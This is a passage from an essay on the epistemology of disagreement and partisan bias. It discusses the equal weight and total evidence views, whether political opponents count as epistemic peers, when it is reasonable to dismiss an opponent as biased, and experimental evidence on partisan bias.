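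Kelly later gave it up because of cases like this one. A mathematician finds a genuine proof of a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain that the conjecture is true. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each independently judges it unsound. Once the whole profession has rejected it, she can't reasonably be as certain as she was before she showed it to anyone. The first colleague's judgment must have given her some reason to be less certain, since otherwise she could have ignored each of them in turn.

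Her proof was sound, so her colleagues' verdicts were misleading, but they were still evidence. Even someone who has reasoned perfectly can't be certain that she has, and a competent colleague's disagreement is higher-order evidence that she may have made a mistake.

### The total evidence view

Kelly's later position, the *total evidence view*, is that both kinds of evidence count. After Carla and Dan compare notes, their evidence consists of the statistics and the facts that Carla arrived at 0.2 and Dan at 0.8. The two verdicts are about equally strong evidence in opposite directions, but the statistics still favour Carla's conclusion. The reasonable credence for both of them is therefore between 0.2 and 0.5, whereas splitting the difference would put them at 0.5.

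Kelly objects that splitting the difference makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. He also describes a case in which two people with the same evidence should both have a credence of 0.3, but have misjudged it and arrived at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet, split the difference and settle on 0.8. If 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for them, they have made a baseless belief reasonable just by averaging their credences, and two members of the same party could do the same with a political belief.

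Christensen answers that a rule about disagreement concerns only one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. Someone can respond correctly to that opinion and still have an unreasonable belief because he misjudged the rest of his evidence. The two people at 0.8 are in that position, and so is Dan if he moves to 0.5, since the statistics should initially have led him to 0.2. Carla is reasonable at 0.5 because she judged the statistics correctly and then responded properly to further evidence, which happened to be misleading.

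In Christensen's view, a third person who knows the statistics and hears from both Carla and Dan should treat their verdicts as canceling out. The statistics should then bring that person's confidence below 0.5. But Carla can't use her own verdict to cancel out Dan's, because she can't use her conclusion to check the reasoning that produced it. Christensen compares her to a volunteer in a drug trial who has a 50 percent chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. The volunteer should be much less confident of his answer to an algebra problem, but his pill gives someone else working on the same problem no reason to doubt their own answer.

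This explains why Carla shouldn't count her own verdict as a vote in her favour, but it doesn't settle whether she is better placed than Dan to know that she judged the statistics well. Kelly thinks she is. If Carla recognises what the statistics support, that recognition gives her some justification for thinking she has judged them correctly, and Dan, who only thinks he recognises it, has less. Kelly grants that the two may feel exactly the same, but denies that they must therefore be equally justified.

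Kelly uses the same idea against the horse-race argument. The total evidence view doesn't entitle Carla to be 70 percent confident in every dispute, and sometimes the evidence will favour Dan. She can conclude from a series of disagreements that she is the better judge, but only if she really has judged the evidence better. Elga considers even this absurd. Kelly replies with the example of a student who seems sensible at the first seminar meeting and then defends one view after another with flimsy arguments. By the end of term, his classmates may reasonably no longer consider him a peer, even though their only evidence is how he handled the questions on which they disagreed.

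The seminar is a more convincing example than the horse race because the classmates have heard the student's arguments, not just his verdicts. But whether the classmates are reasonable depends on how flimsy those arguments really were. Taber and Lodge's experiments suggest that a biased classmate would probably reach the same conclusion about a student whose arguments were good. Kelly acknowledges that people can find it hard to tell their own dogmatism from good judgment.

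The total evidence view and the equal weight view sometimes lead to the same result. The two friends at the horse race have no evidence beyond how the race looked to each of them, so both views require them to suspend judgment. The same goes for two people who add up numbers read aloud, get 5,863 and 5,883, and can't remember the numbers they added. Kelly also agrees that the opinions of very many peers who have judged a question independently can outweigh everything else.

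People rarely form their political views independently, though. If a thousand people hold a view because one teacher or party leader holds it, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that one person's opinion. So the number of people who agree or disagree with Carla shouldn't, by itself, change her confidence much.

### The partisan who is right but can't show it

Suppose that Carla has in fact judged the statistics well, but nothing she says convinces Dan. She has no track record to point to, and no neutral expert has ruled on the question. She and Dan are equally frustrated with each other.

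If she counts him as a peer, and nothing about the circumstances favours her, the equal weight view requires her to think it only 50 percent likely that she is right, even though she judged the statistics well. She will move away from a well-founded opinion, but Christensen would say she has done nothing irrational, because people can follow misleading evidence without reasoning badly.

The extra weight view lets her stay above 50 percent, but it lets Dan do the same. On Enoch's view, she may think Dan is more likely than she is to have made a mistake, though with less confidence than before, as long as her starting beliefs are justified.

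The right-reasons view would let her keep her credence of 0.2. On the total evidence view, she should move some way toward 0.5. Her failure to convince Dan doesn't show that her evidence is poor, because Kelly distinguishes good evidence from evidence that will persuade an opponent. If the two were the same, a sceptic who accepted nothing as evidence would win every argument.

But neither view gives Carla a way to tell whether she is the one who judged the evidence well. Dan can read Kelly too, and he will mistakenly think that he is the one entitled to change his view less, and he may never discover his mistake.

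The choice between these views therefore affects the third premise of the symmetry argument, that one has no good reason to think oneself exempt from bias on the question in dispute. If the independence principle is correct, Carla needs a reason that doesn't depend on her own reading of the statistics, and she doesn't have one. If Kelly is correct, Carla's accurate reading of the statistics can be part of a good reason for her to think herself exempt, so the premise may be true of Dan but false of her.

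## Do political opponents count as equally reliable?

Carla has to give Dan's verdict equal weight only because she counts him as a peer. Many people wouldn't count their political opponents as peers, and Elga thinks this is why the equal weight view doesn't require them to suspend judgment on most of politics. He calls such widespread suspension of judgment spinelessness.

### Ann and Beth

Elga starts with a non-political dispute in which two friends get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922. Each can set aside her own calculation and still know a lot about the other, such as the other's training and record on similar problems. None of that depends on the disputed answer, so they can count each other as peers.

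His political example is about two friends, Ann and Beth (this Ann isn't the supporter of concealed carry). They are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Suppose Ann thinks it is. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to the correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions.

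To apply the equal weight view, Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks which of them would probably be right if they disagreed about it. She still has her opinions on souls, infants and rights, and judged by those opinions, Beth has a poor record on closely related questions. So Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't count her as a peer on this question, however clever and honest she thinks Beth is.

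The people Ann counts as peers about abortion mostly share her views on souls and rights, and such people usually agree with her about abortion too. The equal weight view therefore seldom requires her to suspend judgment.

This doesn't mean Ann can ignore everyone who isn't her peer. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that abortion is permissible, and then learns that Beth, who made up her mind independently, thinks it isn't. The effect on Ann's credence depends on how reliable she thinks Beth is on such questions.

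| Ann's estimate of Beth's reliability | Ann's credence after Beth disagrees |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 |

Beth's disagreement should lower Ann's confidence even if Beth is less reliable than Ann, unless Beth is no better than a coin toss. If Beth is worse than a coin toss, her disagreement should raise Ann's confidence. Elga accepts this for opponents who have been wrong consistently enough on related issues. But Ann would need to think that Beth is wrong more often than a coin toss would be, which is a much stronger claim than that Beth is often wrong.

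### One dispute or several?

Ann is using her own answers to grade Beth's. Beth is mistaken about souls only if Ann is right about them, which Beth denies. If Ann accepts abortion partly because she thinks there are no souls, her view of souls is part of the reasoning that the independence principle tells her to set aside. And if one bias has shaped all of Ann's answers, Beth's supposed mistakes aren't separate pieces of evidence against Beth.

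Elga considers the objection that Ann should treat the whole cluster of issues as a single dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of it. Ann could then no longer count Beth's views on souls and rights against her, and it seems she would have to suspend judgment after all.

He replies that once Ann has set so much aside, there is no fact about what she thinks of Beth's reliability. People can say what they think of Jennifer Lopez setting aside the tabloids, but not setting aside their belief that the Earth exists, because too many of their other beliefs depend on it. Ann may still have opinions about Beth's ability at mathematics or film criticism. But Ann's ethical and political views affect whether she thinks those abilities make someone a good judge of ethics. So the equal weight view implies nothing about the cluster, and Ann doesn't have to suspend judgment.

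Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, doubts that so little would remain. Some intellectual virtues, such as thoughtfulness and insight, seem to matter in every field, and he takes some people's religious views more seriously because he knows they have these virtues. Ann could respect Beth's judgment for the same reason, without first deciding whether there are souls.

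Simpson also argues that Elga's conclusion wouldn't follow even if nothing remained. If Ann can't tell which of them is better placed to judge the cluster, she has no grounds for thinking that *she* is. He finds it "back to front" that a small disagreement with a political ally should lower her confidence while a profound one with an opponent should not.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, Sherman distinguishes two readings of Elga's reply. On the first, Ann can't work out how credible Beth is. That doesn't entitle her to give Beth no credibility, and a rule that people should presume others to be peers until they have evidence to the contrary seems just as plausible. On the second, Ann has to take some of her values for granted to assess anyone, so she can't question them all at once. Sherman accepts that this sometimes happens, but Ann can still ask what led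 Beth so far astray and didn't affect Ann. If she has no answer, she knows that people can be badly wrong about such things and has no reason to think the mistake isn't hers.

Beth can reason the same way, counting Ann's views on souls and rights as mistakes and becoming more confident when Ann disagrees. Imagine 100 such pairs, each disagreeing about a yes-or-no question, in which everyone ends up with a credence of 0.9 in their own answer. Exactly one person in each pair is right, so 100 of the 200 people are right, whereas about 180 would be if their confidence matched their accuracy.

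So people who follow this policy are overconfident as a group. A particular Ann may still be right to be confident. But she needs a reason to think that she is one of the 100, and every Beth can also point to her opponent's views on related issues. On Kelly's view, but not on the equal weight view, Ann's reason could be that she has judged the evidence correctly.

### Opponents whose reliability is unknown

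Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, defends a more cautious version of Elga's reply. She agrees that the deeper a disagreement is, the less common ground the two people have for judging each other. Ann can easily recognise someone as a peer if they share all her moral views except the one on abortion. But she has no independent grounds for thinking that Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with her on every moral question, is equally likely to be right. Vavova points out that Ann also has no independent grounds for thinking Clarisse *less* likely to be right. In such cases, a conciliatory view neither requires Ann to lower her confidence nor establishes that she may keep it.

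What Ann should do then depends on which of two rules she accepts:

- She must move toward her opponent's view unless she has an independent reason to think that she is more likely to be right.
- She must move toward her opponent's view only if she has a good independent reason to think that her opponent is at least as likely to be right.

Vavova argues for the second rule. If Zelda disagrees with Ann about everything, Ann can't have an independent reason to trust herself over Zelda, because no undisputed belief is left to provide one. The first rule would therefore require Ann to revise all her beliefs. Vavova thinks a rule about disagreement shouldn't require this, since asking Ann for an independent reason here amounts to asking her to refute scepticism about everything.

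The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that this only replaces one kind of scepticism with another. If there is no fact about whom Ann would have expected to be right, there also seems to be no fact about what her credence should be after the disagreement. Vavova answers that a conciliatory view covers only the evidence that disagreement provides. Where that evidence doesn't settle what Ann should believe, her other evidence still can. Vavova hopes that this will often allow people to keep their moral beliefs, but she leaves the question of when to a general theory of rationality.

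Machuca thinks that people usually know too little about their opponents and themselves to break the symmetry, and that this lack of information supports suspending judgment. If neither Ann nor Beth can justifiably say that she is better placed, both should suspend judgment, whether or not they are really peers. He asks readers to remember times when they dismissed an opponent and later found that the person was better informed or less biased than they were.

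Vavova's argument against the first rule depends on cases like Zelda's, but political opponents have much more in common than Ann and Zelda do. Simpson describes two friends who disagree about socialised healthcare. After a long discussion, one of them finds that the other is well informed, answers many of her criticisms and makes good ones in return. She has used their common ground to look for an advantage over her friend, and her failure to find one is some evidence that she doesn't have one. Ann can't begin such a search with Zelda. So even on Vavova's rule, many people who have argued with a capable opponent have a reason to become less confident.

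But Machuca seems to ask for too much when he recommends suspending judgment. Suppose Ann has no idea whether Beth's reliability is 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, and considers each equally likely. The average is 0.6, so Beth's disagreement should lower Ann's credence from 0.8 to 0.73, just as it would if Ann knew that Beth's reliability was 0.6. Vavova likewise says that a weak reason to count someone as a peer may call for a small loss of confidence. Machuca could reply that Ann has no basis for these figures, or for trusting her initial credence of 0.8. But that is a doubt about Ann's own reliability, and it would remain even if she knew everything about Beth.

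### Can a verdict be evidence of bias?

Ann might argue more simply that Beth's opinion about abortion is itself a sign that Beth is biased on the issue. Readers debated this argument in response to *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), which argues that in nearly all cases people should follow the balance of opinion among their peers and experts, and give hardly any weight to which view they find most persuasive themselves.

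One reader objected that people can sometimes stop counting others as peers because of their views on the disputed question itself. Many specialists on vague words such as "bald" accept a theory that the reader found extremely implausible. The reader had studied the subject less than the specialists but thought the arguments showed where they had gone wrong. Lewis answered that someone in this position should lose confidence in the arguments rather than the specialists. Otherwise, a crank with a mistaken theory about infinite numbers could conclude that mathematicians are all fools because they reject it.

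The reader replied that, on this view, a person's answer to a question could never be evidence that they are biased about it. If someone denied that it is wrong to torture people for fun, others would reasonably trust her less on the next moral question, and the reader thought they should trust her less on this one too. Lewis responded that almost everyone agrees about torture, so the evidence against her doesn't come from one opponent's opinion alone. On contentious questions, he thought, any such evidence is probably so slight that people do better to ignore it.

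A calculation supports much of what each of them said. Suppose half of all people judge moral questions fairly and are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half are biased and are right 60 percent of the time. If undisputed grounds make a claim 99 percent likely to be true, someone who denies it is about 79 percent likely to be biased. If those grounds make the claim only 50 percent likely, someone who denies it is no more likely to be biased than someone who accepts it. So a verdict can be evidence of bias, as the reader said. But Ann can't treat Beth's verdict as evidence of bias unless Ann has grounds for her own view of abortion that don't depend on the reasoning in dispute.

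### Which political disputes are separable?

Elga's reply works best for disputes in which people can't assess each other without relying on their political outlooks. Whether the death penalty is just may be a dispute of this kind, since the answer may depend on what people think about desert, rights and the state. Many factual disputes are different, such as whether the death penalty deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s, which depends on crime figures and how to analyse them. Carla can judge Dan's skill from his training and his work on non-political statistics, such as crop yields. She could set aside everything she believes about criminal justice and still have good grounds for counting him as a peer.

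Vavova warns that even a question about deterrence can be hard to judge, because there may be too many charts to take in or political leanings may distort how people read them. Either problem makes both Carla and Dan less reliable, but it doesn't favour either of them unless one of them has reason to think the other is more affected.

Some moral disputes are separable too. Elga grants that if Ann and Beth disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might well have to count Beth as a peer, or nearly one, and give her view significant weight. Vavova accepts that people in this position should often suspend judgment. She doesn't find this absurd, because the evidence on hard moral questions is unclear and people have a personal stake in the answers.

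Elga thinks such cases are only a small portion of heated disagreements, but their share partly depends on how people divide up their disputes. A supporter and an opponent of concealed carry may be unable to assess each other's views on whether there is a right to carry a gun, but they can still be peers on whether violent crime rose in the states that allowed concealed carry.

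## When is it reasonable to dismiss an opponent as biased?

Suppose Ann, who supports concealed carry, and Ben, who opposes it, disagree about whether it reduces violent crime. Even if they started out as peers on that question, Ann would have a reason to discount Ben's verdict if she learned that he was biased. Ballantyne notes that philosophers with conciliatory views and those with steadfast views both accept this. He uses the term *debunking* for reasoning from the premise that someone is biased about a claim to the conclusion that one should trust that person's opinion of it less. The conclusion follows easily enough, since a biased person is to some degree unreliable, but it is hard to find a good reason to accept the premise.

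People can't avoid dismissing some opponents as biased, because nobody has time to check everything they hear. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick discussed politics patiently and at length but never agreed. Putnam decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick from having a certain kind of sensitivity about politics, and at least partly for that reason, Putnam didn't change his own views. Ballantyne considers four ways to support a charge like Putnam's and concludes that people have good reason to make such charges less often than they would like.

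### "I'm right, so he must be biased"

Ann could start from her own view that concealed carry reduces crime and infer that Ben is wrong. He has read the same studies, is as clever as she is, and has had plenty of time to correct a slip, so she could conclude that bias is the only explanation left.

Ballantyne calls this the *Dogmatic Dismissal Strategy*. Ann is using her own answer to the disputed question to assess Ben, which the independence principle forbids. But people who reject that principle should avoid the strategy too. Ballantyne objects that Ann could use it to dismiss anyone who disagreed with her, including recognised experts, so disagreement would never require her to change her mind.

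### Evidence that nobody could reasonably resist

Some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever, seem sincere, and know about the photographs of the Earth from space. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks what anyone can say about them except that they are "intellectually perverse". If perversity includes bias, his reasoning is that these people have evidence that compels a certain belief, yet they don't hold it, and bias is the best explanation.

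Van Inwagen relies on the strength of the evidence, not just on his own verdict. Ballantyne accepts the inference in this case, and also against scientists who take oil industry money and deny well-supported claims about climate change. He doubts that the inference helps much elsewhere, because people have no reason to think their evidence is so strong in most of the disagreements they care about.

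On concealed carry, for example, the National Research Council's 2004 review found the evidence inconclusive, so it wouldn't have been perverse of Ben to remain unconvinced. Ann may still feel that the evidence is compelling, as many people on both sides do. A better sign of compelling evidence is that even people who would prefer the opposite conclusion accept it, as nearly everyone accepts that the Earth is round.

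The opponent must also have seen the evidence. Someone who grew up among people who mention climate change only to dismiss it may never have heard the case for it. The evidence against his view is overwhelming, but the best explanation for his error could be ignorance rather than bias.

### Aksel's father

Ballantyne takes his next example from Christensen. A woman at a high-school music contest is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat says the opposite, and then she finds out that he is Aksel's father. She can now discount his opinion, because most parents can't judge their own children's playing impartially. That reason doesn't depend on who played better, and she could have known it before the contest.

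To illustrate how much she should discount the father's verdict, suppose he would prefer Aksel 95 percent of the time when Aksel was better and 80 percent of the time when Kirsten was. If the woman is 80 percent confident that Kirsten was better, his verdict for Aksel should lower her confidence only to 77 percent. The same verdict from a neutral listener who is right 80 percent of the time should lower it to 50 percent.

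If the father instead admits that Kirsten was better, the woman's credence should rise to 0.94, the same as if the neutral listener had agreed with her, because he would rarely admit this if it weren't true. So his bias lets her largely ignore his praise of Aksel, but it doesn't make that praise a reason to favour Kirsten, and it makes him worth listening to when he goes against his own son. Similarly, Ann could discount a gun dealer's praise of concealed carry but should take notice if he says it doesn't reduce crime.

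Being a father isn't always enough to justify a charge of bias. Ballantyne imagines that Aksel's father is a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouring his own students. That training might also correct for the effect of fatherhood. Ballantyne therefore starts with three conditions for the charge: a factor tends to bias judgments about the question, the factor applies to the opponent, and one knows of nothing that counteracts it.

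The last condition is too easy to meet, because someone can meet it by never looking for a corrective. People who assume that their own view is objective tend to look for what has distorted an opponent's judgment rather than what might have improved it. So Ballantyne suggests adding the condition that one has searched properly for correctives.

The other two conditions are harder to meet than they look. People have only a rough idea of what causes bias, and they sometimes overestimate how self-interested others are. They also tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation. When a cyclist crashes, they think he is reckless, though he may be a good rider who was late for an appointment. Similarly, Ann might attribute Ben's angry tone to a hatred of guns when he is angry because somebody has just insulted him.

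A listener can also discount testimony without accusing the speaker of anything. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will find experts to support her side. The juror may give an expert's opinion less weight because of how the lawyer chose him, even if the expert is fair. The same applies to a television programme that invites only economists who agree with its host.

### When the charge hits both parties

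Suppose the woman in the next seat is Kirsten's mother. She can still point out that parents favour their own children, but this now applies to her too. If she has the same tendency as Aksel's father, and nothing but her own verdict to go on, her credence that Kirsten was better should be only 0.54. His disagreement should then lower it to 0.5. She is right to discount his opinion, but this does her almost no good, because allowing for her own bias has already brought her credence close to 0.5.

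This is why Ballantyne allows the strategy only when one has no reason to think a similar factor applies to oneself. Factors can be similar even if they bias people in different directions. The two parents favour different children, and Ann likes guns while Ben dislikes them, but each pair shares the same type of bias. Ann can dismiss Ben as biased and stay confident only if the charge applies to him and not to her, as it might if a campaign group paid his salary and she had no comparable stake.

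She also cannot decide this by looking inward, because introspection misses many biases. For that reason, Ballantyne thinks people should sometimes suspect that they share a bias they see in others.

### The pilot and the oxygen detector

The philosopher Richard Fumerton describes a different way to discount opponents. Well-known and respected intellectuals disagree with him about philosophy and politics. Though he admits that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk", he thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many other academics, and therefore a more neutral perspective on many of these questions.

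In Ballantyne's reconstruction, Fumerton argues that one side has made a mistake because of bias, that he isn't biased, and that his opponents therefore must be. He doesn't need any particular fact about them, such as a family tie. But he needs to show that bias explains the mistake better than an ordinary slip or a difference in evidence. Even a small difference in evidence can sometimes justify a large difference in opinion.

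Fumerton also needs a good reason to think he is unbiased. Ballantyne argues that Fumerton's confidence in his own neutrality is weak evidence of it, because the blind spot experiments found that people in general tend to judge themselves unbiased. Ballantyne doesn't claim to know that Fumerton is biased, but someone who knows about those experiments needs a reason to think they don't apply to him.

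Ballantyne borrows an example from Elga to explain what sort of reason would be enough. Earhart is flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet and has calculated how much fuel she has left. She knows that pilots at this height often suffer from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgment but leaves people feeling that they are thinking clearly. Her calculation looks right to her, but it would probably look right even if she were hypoxic. Repeating it won't help much, because she would be relying on the same brain. She needs a method that she can reasonably think the altitude hasn't affected, such as an oxygen detector.

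People do sometimes fail to notice that they are impaired. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues shut themselves in a steel chamber and lowered the air pressure. In one test, two of them planned to spend an hour at the lowest pressure they thought they could bear without serious impairment. Onlookers saw that they were blue and shaking and opened the emergency tap. The notes from inside include a barely legible complaint about whoever had opened it. The onlookers could judge the two men's condition better than the men could, partly because they were breathing normal air. Most people watching a political dispute lack that advantage, because they are subject to the same kinds of bias as the people in it.

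Fumerton's claim to self-knowledge seems to rest on looking inward, which isn't much like using an oxygen detector. Ballantyne considers whether training could do better and is pessimistic. According to the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, people can correct a bias only if they are aware of their own mental processes, can control them, have a correct theory of what distorts them, and are motivated enough. Even arguing against one's first judgment can backfire, because people who struggle to find counterarguments may become more convinced that they were right.

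Looking at one's own behaviour seems more promising. A reader of a blog post on bias, crediting the journalist Jonathan Chait, suggests a test based on political scandals that have nothing to do with policy. If a voter always finds her own party's scandals trivial and the other party's outrageous, she probably shouldn't trust her judgment on more political questions either. She learns more from failing this test than from passing it, since she could be fair about scandals and still be biased about guns.

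The comparison with Earhart also has limits. Severe hypoxia can make a calculation worthless, while a political bias may only make Ann judge some studies a little too generously. She may need to lose less confidence than a pilot, but she needs some evidence about how strong the bias is, and feeling that she is being fair doesn't provide it.

### Why each side sees bias in the other

Ballantyne wants people to judge bias by methods that don't depend on which side they take. Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, argues that people can legitimately use their views on the topic to judge who is biased. He claims that rationality often requires people to believe that those who disagree with them are biased, even if they know nothing about how their opponents formed their views.

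This follows from his account of bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate the quality of twenty studies of concealed carry, ten that favour it and ten that don't. Ben gives every favourable study a lower score than Ann does, and every unfavourable one a higher score. If Ann's scores are accurate, Ben's err consistently against concealed carry. As long as she trusts her scores, she has to think he is biased, even if she knows nothing about his motives or his experience with guns. A single disagreement wouldn't commit her to this, since one wrong score could be an accident.

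Ben can reason from his own scores in the same way. Kelly uses this to explain why people accused of bias so often return the accusation ("you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!"). Each side's charge follows from its view of the topic. A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) quotes Kelly's comparison with a religious student who believes that his religion is true but won't say that incompatible religions are mistaken. Just as the student can't stably hold both attitudes, Ann can't stably trust all her scores while considering Ben's equally good.

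"Biased" may be a milder word here than it sounds. Another reviewer objects that people who once thought the sun went round the Earth were wrong but not biased, because they followed the evidence they had. But Kelly counts truth among the norms a person can depart from, and allows that someone can be biased with no inner fault. Given her scores, Ann must therefore think that Ben keeps missing the truth in one direction, but she need not think that he is dishonest or believes what he likes.

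So far, Kelly's and Ballantyne's views are compatible. Ann's charge that Ben is biased is a consequence of her view, so she can't use it to protect that view. If she is 75 percent confident that her scores are accurate, this reasoning makes her only 75 percent confident that Ben is biased. If his disagreement should make her less sure of her scores, it should also make her less sure of the charge.

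### Is it enough to be unbiased?

Kelly goes further. According to Matheson (2024), in *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, Kelly holds that someone who isn't biased can rely on that fact to conclude that her opponent is biased. This resembles Fumerton's argument, but whether the person *is* unbiased matters more than whether she has checked.

Kelly supports this view with two ideas from recent epistemology. One is that some reasoning is permissible even though it assumes what an opponent denies. The other is that a person in a good situation can have justification that a person in a bad one lacks, even if the bad one seems just as good from the inside. A common example is that someone awake can know that she is awake, although a dreamer may be just as sure that she is awake.

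Matheson argues that both ideas face serious difficulties. He also thinks Kelly neglects the *new evil demon* intuition. Imagine a person whose experiences and reasoning are exactly like Ann's, except that a demon deceives her about everything. Nearly all her beliefs about the world are false, but many philosophers find it obvious that they are as reasonable as Ann's. If so, a biased person could be as reasonable as an unbiased one to whom everything seems the same.

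A critical review of *Bias* makes a similar objection with the example of Truenorth, a man with an innate sense of direction and no evidence that he has it. His friends blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He gets it right ten times in a row, but nobody tells him. The reviewer thinks Truenorth is no more rational in trusting his answer than someone who has guessed correctly. On this view, being unbiased may make Ann more reliable than Ben without making her more rational.

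The objection is right that reliability isn't sufficient, but Truenorth is a poor model for most political disputes because he has no reason for pointing where he does. Ann has crime figures and studies, and if she has judged them well, she has good reasons for her view, even if she can't prove to Ben that she has judged them well. Whether she is entitled to trust those reasons is the same question as in the dispute about the total evidence view.

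In *Bias Defended* (2024), his reply to Matheson, Kelly still holds that unbiased people are *generally* better able than biased ones to resist doubt when others disagree with them. But this is only a comparison, so Ann could be better placed than Ben and still have to lower her confidence. The dreaming example also makes Ann's position look better than it is. People who are awake usually have no particular reason to suspect they are dreaming, whereas Earhart has a reason to suspect hypoxia even when she has plenty of oxygen. Anyone who knows about the bias blind spot is in a position more like Earhart's, and Kelly himself treats that knowledge as a complication.

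He also speculates that the "rich get richer", because people with accurate views of a topic judge sources well, which makes their views more accurate, while people with biased views choose bad sources and their views get worse. If he is right, it is risky to judge sources only by whether they agree with oneself. A small initial bias could grow for years, even if each decision about whom to trust seemed reasonable.

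### A bias for every position

Accusations of bias are also easy to make. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander argues that people can find a bias behind any position. A critic could explain support for colonising the moon by pointing to science fiction, patriotic memories of the moon landing, or lobbying by aerospace companies, and could explain opposition by pointing to a dislike of technology, an inborn preference for green landscapes, or a habit of ignoring distant benefits. Some supposed biases may just rename the opinion they are meant to explain. If "anti-tech populism" means only that people want to regulate technology companies, it doesn't explain why they want to.

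It can be unclear which person to suspect of bias. Alexander imagines a plumber and a teacher who disagree about a pay cut for teachers. The teacher has much more to lose, but she probably knows more about teaching. Ehrlinger and colleagues found that people tend to say a personal stake gives insight when their own side has one and causes bias when the other side does.

If Ann could have found a bias in Ben whatever he believed, then finding one tells her hardly anything about whether he is right. Alexander thinks that most accusations are useless for this reason, and also because they contain nothing new. A straight man already knows that he is a straight man, and telling him that this might bias him leaves him with nothing to do about it. But Alexander allows the charge in certain cases:

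- It gives the other person surprising information. He may not know that the company that makes a drug also ran the study showing that it works.
- Someone can put a number on the bias. If 90 percent of social scientists were registered Democrats, critics could do more than trade stories about what might sway them.
- There is a less biased alternative. A person who distrusts drug companies' research can look for studies from independent laboratories, but a person who thinks that all economists favour capitalism has nobody else to ask.

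The share of Democrats among social scientists would show that any party bias mostly pushes one way, but not how much their politics changes their findings. Ann would need to know that to decide how far to discount them. Alexander also makes an exception for private conversations between people who trust each other, where he takes a possible bias seriously if a well-meaning friend raises it.

His warning shouldn't lead anyone to treat all sources as equally biased, which the philosopher Dan Williams calls the problem of flattening in *The "Everyone Is Biased" Bias*, published in Persuasion. He thinks everyone is biased, but some people much more than others. He also thinks that practices such as fact-checking, peer review and published corrections make some institutions more trustworthy, even though they often fall short. These practices help someone like Ann because she can check whether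 a newspaper prints corrections without first deciding whether it is right about guns.

### A test for both sides

Before dismissing an opponent as biased, a person can ask five questions. The table applies them to Ann and Ben, using some invented details about each.

| Question | Ann's charge against Ben | Ben's charge against Ann |
|---|---|---|
| What suggests bias, apart from the disputed view? | He disliked guns long before he read any crime studies. | She owns handguns and belongs to a shooting club. |
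| How much does this affect people's verdicts? | Experiments show an effect on average; its size in Ben is unknown. | The same evidence applies, and its size in Ann is unknown. |
| Could anything correct for it? | He teaches statistics and once gave up a favourite study after finding an error. | She has publicly criticised weak studies that support her view. |
| Does the same type of bias apply to the accuser? | Yes, because she likes guns. | Yes, because he dislikes them. |
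| Is there a less biased source? | The National Research Council's 2004 review, which found the evidence inconclusive. | The same review. |

Each of them has a real reason to suspect the other of bias, but neither can dismiss the other on these grounds. Both probably have the same type of bias, both have shown that they sometimes resist it, and the best neutral source doesn't support a confident answer either way.

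People often forget to ask whether a charge of bias also applies to themselves. The Public Discourse reviewer, who opposes abortion, recalls that a colleague who supported abortion rights wondered how he could teach the subject fairly. He asked her whether a professor who agreed with her would have the same difficulty. "But that's different", she said. She may have had a good reason that she didn't give, and we have only his account. But a view on either side could affect how a professor chooses readings and marks essays, so she needed a reason to worry only about his view.

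The result changes if Ann learns something that applies only to Ben's evidence. Suppose she discovers that a gun-control group paid for his favourite study, which covers eight states, and left out the states where crime had fallen. Ben didn't know this, Ann can show it without assuming anything about whether concealed carry works, and both can check the figures for the missing states. Ann may now discount the study. Ben may likewise discount one of her studies if a gun manufacturer chose the states. Neither discovery would entitle them to ignore the other's remaining evidence.

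## Is one political side more biased than the other?

Ann could admit that she and Ben are both biased about guns but still discount his verdict more than her own, because she thinks people on his side are generally more biased. Many partisans think this about their opponents. Ditto and colleagues asked 951 American visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats considered Republicans substantially more biased, and Republicans thought the reverse, so at least one group was wrong.

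### How experiments measure partisan bias

A fair test of bias shouldn't depend on which side is right about politics, so psychologists give people the same information and change only which side it favours. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of capital punishment to rate the quality of invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. The studies came in two versions, with the same methods but opposite results. Both groups rated the research higher when its result supported their own view, and the gap between the ratings measures the bias.

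Other experiments change the source instead of the result. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans the same welfare policies, but told some that most Democrats in Congress strongly supported them and others that most Republicans did. Members of both parties liked a policy more when they were told their own party backed it.

Ditto and colleagues combined 51 such experiments, with 18,815 American participants, in a meta-analysis. They included only experiments in which both liberals and conservatives judged the information itself, for example by rating the quality of a study. They left out work like Taber and Lodge's, in which people read different arguments for each side, because one side's arguments might really have been better.

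Bias here is expressed as a correlation, which is zero if people judge welcome and unwelcome information alike. It averaged 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. Suppose we pick one rating at random from people who saw the welcome version and one from people who saw the unwelcome version. By a standard conversion, the first rating would be higher about 63 percent of the time among liberals and 65 percent among conservatives, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. The difference between the two groups within each experiment averaged 0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. So the experiments give no sign of a large average difference in either direction.

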